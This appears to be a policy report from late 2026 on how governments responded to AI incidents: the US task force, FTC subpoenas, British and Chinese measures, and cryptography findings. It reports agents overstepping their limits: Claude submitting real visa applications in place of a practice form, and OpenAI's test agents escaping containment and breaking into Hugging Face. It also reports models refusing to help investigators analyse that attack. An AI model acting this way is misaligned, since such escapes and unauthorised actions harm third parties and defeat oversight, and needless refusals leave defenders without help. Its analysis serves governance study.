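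For now, companies have to use both "AI" and "superintelligence", because state laws and most contracts still refer to AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that even some federal agencies had not switched by early December, although Trump had called people who don't use the new term "the enemy". On 4 December Trump defended the name, but he also said the technology "might be too super" at times and called for some care.

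### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It plans to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

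The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. The group's first case came within days, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted visa applications to the State Department. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

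Claude had filed the applications in May and August, and Anthropic reported them to the government itself. SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the model did not break into anything. But the task force responded that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. Its leaders also warned companies against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

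The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120-day period for its report, due around 12 February 2027. Michael took on the job of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It would cover both main cyber risks, since a jailbreak helps a person misuse a model and a breach may involve an agent that attacked without instructions. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the September accord.

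The task force also asked the president's council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI risk. The report's three subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg. No known federal law requires companies to meet the demand for immediate disclosure, and nobody had defined which events count as incidents or what "immediately" means. California gives companies 15 days and defines incidents much more narrowly, but a court can enforce its deadline.

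The leading companies still have reasons to cooperate with the reporting system. The Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and one of the task force's leaders runs an agency that can demand documents and testimony. These reasons matter mainly to companies that fear further government action.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during model training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May. Most of the spring's guidance on agents dealt with later stages.

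*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Most American securities brokers must belong to such a body, which can fine or expel them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once led. An AI version with voluntary membership and no penalties would add little to the companies' promise in the accord to meet regularly and agree on standards.

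### The FTC's demands

In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations that began over the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

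The agency is relying on its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices. A company acts deceptively if it misleads customers about something that matters to their decisions. It acts unfairly if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A false claim that a company monitors all its agents would fit the definition of deception fairly well. A break-in at another company fits less easily, because the victim may never have been the developer's customer or relied on anything it said.

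The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. It can instead seek an order that governs the company's conduct for years, and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. It has used such orders to make companies with poor data security adopt security programmes and submit to regular outside assessments. An order against an AI developer could similarly require network checks before every hacking test. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

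A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that either company broke the law, but it can produce facts that voluntary reports leave out. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach by invitation and within agreed limits, whereas the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands. FTC investigations are normally confidential, however, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings or settles a case.

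### Britain, from data centres to a compact

The British debate moved from domestic emergency powers towards an international agreement. An amendment proposed in May 2026 would have created emergency powers to shut down data centres. The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress would instead have officials order a particular company to stop its model. Shutting down a data centre could also stop an open model that no developer controls, running on servers an attacker has rented in Britain. But it may also interrupt hospital records or bank payments that run in the same building, and it would not stop servers in other countries.

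The response to the summer's incidents was milder. In August a British regulator confirmed that it was monitoring reports of rogue agents, according to The Next Web. By then AISI had disclosed its own July incident. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's four subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

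The compact would go further than the American accord on disclosure if "disclosure" means telling someone outside the company. So far, the compact is only a list of subjects. An agreement that humans should control AI would not specify how a developer must isolate an agent or how soon the developer must report an escape. The Bletchley and Seoul summits produced similarly broad promises.

Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for that order is that American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, and a British law could not easily control how they run tests in California or Beijing. But Parliament could already require any company that serves British customers to report serious incidents, much as California requires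 of developers based elsewhere, and waiting for the G20 delays that simpler step.

American support is also doubtful. Kratsios argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation in a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to Wiley's account of Executive Order 14434. A compact of voluntary principles might avoid that objection, but one with inspections or binding reports probably would not.

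### China's draft export list

China already has a general Cybersecurity Law that forbids people to break into networks, steal data, or supply programs made specifically for such attacks. The ban on intrusion plainly applies to someone who directs an agent to attack. The ban on supplying attack programs is harder to apply to a general coding agent, because its maker can say it was built for ordinary work. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of Chinese networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. This duty falls on whoever runs the affected network, so a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face might have to report a break-in without knowing its source.

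The main new measure of the autumn was China's proposal on 16 October to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

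This is almost the reverse of the American position in June. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic required a licence even for foreigners' remote use of Fable 5. The Chinese draft restricts moving the technology but not using it remotely. This avoids the legal difficulty that troubled American lawyers, but does little to keep a foreign attacker from using a Chinese model online.

China's draft export-control list would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The exemptions make the list look better suited to keeping valuable technology in China than to preventing cyberattacks, and nothing in these proposals would keep an agent inside a test environment.

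Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so the draft had some practical effect immediately.

### Attacks with cheap open models

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre said the attacks were of a familiar kind but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

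On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access, and a single campaign can produce many reports.

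Few of the rules on AI developers cover the models these attackers are using. The White House's voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 excludes open models. The state laws do not exempt them, but a cheap model was probably not trained with enough computing power for the laws to apply to its developer. The EU's threshold is lower, and Article 55 applies to open models with systemic risk on the European market. But its duties fall on the developer, who cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

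Filters and identity checks do not help against an open model running on an attacker's own machine. Illicitly resold access is easier to fight because the requests still pass through the developer's computers, where staff can detect suspicious patterns and close the accounts.

The remaining protections are computer crime law, which applies whatever model the attacker uses, and the defences of the people under attack. Prosecution is difficult when the attacker is abroad or works for a foreign government. The British centre found that ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the attacks, which suggests that spending on software updates and better passwords would currently prevent more harm than another rule on frontier models. This could change if open models catch up with the systems that developers now reserve for vetted defenders.

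### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies told the US government first. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

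On 2 December the NSA had already urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

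Even a perfect sandbox would not contain this sort of risk, because the agents' dangerous output was an idea that a person could write down and share. Controlling who sees the results therefore matters more than controlling network traffic. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Most of the reporting rules also wouldn't cover the mathematical discovery, because a discovery that has harmed nobody falls outside the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act, pending in the House, might have covered it as a dangerous ability, depending on how the Commerce Department wrote the rules. The companies reported it anyway, and officials had time to warn the operators of sensitive networks before the public announcement.

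The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement of 5 December did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing cryptography research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The argument for a pause is that replacing cryptography across banks, governments and ordinary devices takes years, and every new result before then could help an attacker.

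The companies' account gives her argument some support. Two competitors found weaknesses separately and disclosed them together, though it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. If two American companies could find such weaknesses, a foreign laboratory with a comparable model might too, and it would have no reason to tell the NSA. A pause that bound only Anthropic and OpenAI would then leave defenders with less warning of which algorithms to replace. Restricting publication for a few months seems easier to justify than stopping the work, provided the people responsible for replacing vulnerable systems learn enough to know where to start.

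## How far single incidents changed policy

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline three days after their release because of a private warning about their safeguards. The Hugging Face breach a month later was far more public and caused damage, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response. Two theories from political science help explain why some incidents change policy and others mostly lead to hearings.

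### Focusing events and policy windows

Thomas Birkland, who studies how disasters push problems onto a government's agenda, defined a "potential focusing event" in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his definition, which covers events that are sudden and relatively rare, that do harm or reveal a possible future harm to a particular place or community, and that are "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously". They are called "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) adds that interest groups often mobilise afterwards, either to widen the issue or to contain it.

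Single incidents vary widely in how much they change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings get enormous attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues cite research showing that openings for new policy usually come from accumulated experience and rarely from a single event. They also warn that a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned from the event, because many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

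John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (1984) argues that policy changes when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have a reason and a chance to adopt it (summarised in Cairney and Zahariadis, *Multiple streams analysis*, 2016). Kingdon called this a window of opportunity, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention moves quickly but proposals take a long time to develop, so a proposal often has to exist before the crisis. In Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". A proposal that advances after a crisis may fit it badly because somebody wrote it for a different problem.

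Research on AI incidents is thinner. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile cases of discrimination, secrecy and surveillance with some narrow changes, including a law on AI in job interviews and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that precedes a larger one, leads to useful change. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls it a fantasy to expect such events to bring easy support for regulation.

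### Five incidents and what followed

The table counts 90 days from each of five dates: 13 November 2025, and 7 April, 12 June, 21 July and 5 December 2026. It includes measures plausibly connected to each event, even where there is no proof that the event caused them.

| Incident | What already existed | Proposed or announced within 90 days | What took legal effect | Point of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
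| Espionage report | SB 53, enacted but not yet in force; the EU Code | A House hearing | Nothing traceable to the report | Mainly release and access |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Voluntary government testing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Testing agreements with three more developers; Executive Order 14409 | The order, which binds agencies but not developers | Testing; release and access |
| Safeguard bypass | The 2018 export control law | The AI Incident Reporting Act; the Kill Switch Act | A worldwide licence requirement, for 18 days | Release and access |
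| Hugging Face breach | Drafts of all three main House bills; a fixed date for EU enforcement | Formal introduction of two of the bills; the September accord; federal guidance on training incidents | No new statute; regulators used existing powers | Security of internal use; reporting; shutdown |
| Cryptography findings | Post-quantum standards | A reported request to pause research, so far | Nothing known by 5 December | None fits well; internal security is closest |

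The bypass had the strongest legal consequences because the Commerce Department already had a legal tool that it could use in an afternoon. Yet the bypass fits Birkland's definition poorly, since officials knew about it before the public did and it had no known victims. The Hugging Face breach fits much better because it caused sudden harm to a named victim, which told the public within days. However, any new duty on developers needed a majority in Congress.

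In these cases, officials' existing powers explain the speed of the response better than the severity of the event does. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly since these were the most prominent.

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview is probably the clearest example of a single event changing policy. Within weeks, the Trump administration was asking for early access to new models. There had been no public incident, and the company's description of what its model could do was enough to prompt the request. The espionage report had far less effect, and four months after it came out, New York narrowed its definition of a reportable incident to match California's.

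Most of the binding laws did not come from any of these incidents. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 predate all five, and Illinois copied most of SB 53's text. In June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) urged the state to act because "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely".

According to the same report, prosecutors and courts had to apply existing law when Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, before there were rules for such an incident. The response to the Hugging Face breach also relied on existing law. The European Commission sent requests for information, the FTC used its consumer protection powers, and a nonprofit sued under California's computer crime law.

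The effect of that breach is also hard to isolate because Anthropic, Meta, AISI and Google all disclosed incidents in the two months after it. DeLeo and colleagues note that if evidence of a problem builds up quickly enough, it can affect an agenda much as a sudden disaster does. These disclosures may have contributed as much as the breach itself to the September accord's promise to prevent unintended hacking.

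### The date on the Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act was apparently drafted before OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Every page of the bill that Representative Lieu's office posted bears the stamp "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)". Lieu and Representative Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, and their press release cites the breach.

On 13 July Hugging Face was still removing the last agents from its systems. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The bill's drafters therefore could not have been responding to OpenAI's breach. A document code beside the stamp ends in 13, which may be a version number. If so, they had been working on the bill for some time.

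The bill's contents support the same conclusion, because a drafter who wanted to cover OpenAI's breach would hardly have excluded incidents during structured testing.

Kingdon's account fits this sequence well, and the other two bills followed a similar pattern. Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had circulated a draft that month. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article posted on 6 August, calls the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic "warning shots" and presents all three bills as part of the answer.

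The stamp dates only one version of the text. The original idea could have come from the June suspension of Anthropic's models, the other event in the press release. The breach may also have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill and how many people noticed it. It may have brought in Moran as a sponsor, since the stamped text names only Lieu, but he could have agreed earlier, and his own bill shows that he was already interested in the subject.

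The posted copy also has blanks where the bill number and committee should be, so the sponsors could have changed the text before they filed it. Comparing it with the official text of H.R. 9917 would show whether they did. If the two are identical, the breach did not affect the bill's wording, but it could still help the bill pass in a later Congress.

### Better evidence or a distraction

One view is that people learn things from incidents that they could not learn from forecasts. Laseter, of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, argues in the school's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that testing can expose risks that neither developers nor regulators fully anticipate. The Hugging Face breach supports this. Benchmarks had shown that models could exploit software flaws, but they could not have shown that agents would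 join an attack because other agents were doing so, or that staff would let the test continue after an alert. The breach also tested SB 53, whose definition of an incident probably did not cover it.

Governments still have reason to act before incidents occur. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive, since those rules help to produce it. The definition of an incident also affects what evidence governments receive. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that the volunteer-run AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while recent regulation tends to use narrower categories. An official who saw only the legally required reports would therefore not learn of many near misses.

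The opposing view is that incidents draw attention to whatever is most dramatic. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends automated tools to flag incidents that got wide media coverage but did little harm. At a panel described in IAPP's *AI risks are here*, one speaker said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation", because timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter.

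On 23 July, the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights its developer was about to release. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. Less than two weeks later, the White House showed companies a review framework that exempted open models. Officials had other reasons for the exemption, but this careful assessment seems to have had much less influence than the break-ins did. By November, growing numbers of attackers were using cheap open models.

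The way people describe an incident can also favour one remedy over another. Saying that a model "went rogue" points to an off switch as the obvious remedy, while saying that engineers failed to isolate it points to a containment standard. Congress has a bill for an off switch but none devoted to a containment standard. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the word "rogue" because it shifts responsibility away from the people who turned off the safeguards and built the test environment. But they go too far when they claim that the models simply did what they had been told, because OpenAI had instructed its agents to use only the intended flaw.

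A more pessimistic argument is that incidents don't change what competing companies have to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally. That harm cancels out when a company compares leading with following, so a warning shot has little effect unless governments respond by changing the incentives, for example by making developers liable. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training after the breach is a modest counterexample, though work on the more capable Astra continued.

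### Whether disclosure brought more disclosure, or penalties

Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay in a personal newsletter, treats this as more important than the Hugging Face breach. The search and the preparations for an outside review turned up four incidents. This is good evidence that one disclosure can lead to others, at least at a company willing to look. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after journalists learned of them.

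Companies had some reason to fear that being open about incidents would hurt them. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered marketing materials as well as records of security incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Google, which had kept quiet about its model's break-ins, was not publicly named as a recipient.

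Anthropic and Google are the most useful comparison because both had incidents during tests at Irregular. Anthropic published its first three within a week of finding them and then faced a federal demand for documents. But Anthropic's models had exposed production data and spread a malicious package, while Google said its model had done no harm. The FTC's inquiry also covers other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connects the inquiry with scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents, which suggests that the failure to disclose them was part of the problem. No public evidence shows that any agency has fined or targeted a company for disclosing an incident.

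Even without a fine, a long investigation is expensive, and a company's lawyers may advise it to disclose less next time. Laseter warns that rules that discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed. The Kill Switch Act would make a small concession to this concern by requiring officials to consider, when setting a penalty, whether the company voluntarily disclosed the violation. The bill doesn't specify how much disclosure should reduce the penalty.

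Outside pressure can also make a company more open. After the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic set up a programme that lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and publish it at a time agreed with the company. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks remained closed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. That may be right, though a published jailbreak for biological weapons could also do damage that is harder to undo.

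In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, argued that voluntary channels were generally better than formal reporting for near misses and early warnings. OpenAI's record weakens this argument. Its agents had reached the internet without permission by late May, but there is no public sign that the company warned other developers or the government before the breach. An August article in Fortune (2026) concluded that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system", though it credited OpenAI and Anthropic for their disclosures.

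A company that discloses an incident also gets an early chance to shape the response. OpenAI asked California for stricter rules a month after announcing its own incidents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its experience makes its advice worth hearing, but a large company can also afford to comply with new rules more easily than its smaller competitors.

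### From the release of models to internal testing

Until July, American officials concentrated on who could use a finished model. The testing agreements, Executive Order 14409 and the letter to Anthropic all concerned release or access. In August Woodward and Rogoyski criticised this focus, arguing that much of the near-term risk came from how organisations deploy and contain models. They added that even organisations that don't build frontier models can practise containment on their own systems.

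After the breach, attention shifted towards incidents during training and testing. The September accord covers hacking by models during training, the European Commission asked developers whether their test environments were secure, and American agencies published advice on incidents during training. *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, a Bloomberg editorial republished by Advisor Perspectives, called for outside audits of test environments and confidential reports of serious incidents, perhaps with legal protection for responsible researchers. But none of this created a binding containment standard, and the White House framework still focused on models close to release.

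The breach supported arguments for stricter testing rules, but also for releasing strong models more widely. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so its investigators used a Chinese open-weight model. *The Courtesy Regime* reports that they found about four times as many leaked secrets with this model as in their initial search. The Bloomberg editorial therefore called for giving defenders broad access to the best models, with tighter limits on unsupervised internet connections and on access to credentials.

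### What aviation learns from one accident

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died, but US law still required the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate. The board is independent of the airlines and the agency that regulates them, and it can demand records and interview staff. Within five weeks it reported that four bolts meant to hold the panel had been missing. It traced the problem to work at Boeing's factory, where nobody had properly recorded the panel's removal.

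METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation and within agreed limits, without the board's powers. An investigator with those powers could have asked why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, and whether other developers' package servers had the same weakness. Regulators could then have checked for that weakness elsewhere, much as airlines inspected the panels on other aircraft.

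The board investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign legal blame. Plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use its report on the cause as evidence, but they can establish the facts in other ways. A similar arrangement might make AI companies less afraid of disclosure without hiding the evidence from victims.

Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, which gives aviation an advantage over AI. Laseter argues that AI systems change too quickly for anyone to evaluate them like more mature technologies. A finding about one model's behaviour might be out of date within months, but findings about network controls, alerts and the authority to stop a test would probably stay useful longer.

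Even a compulsory investigation can fail if the records are gone. The aircraft's cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident before anyone saved the audio. The board had been recommending 25-hour recorders since 2018, and Congress required them four months after the accident.
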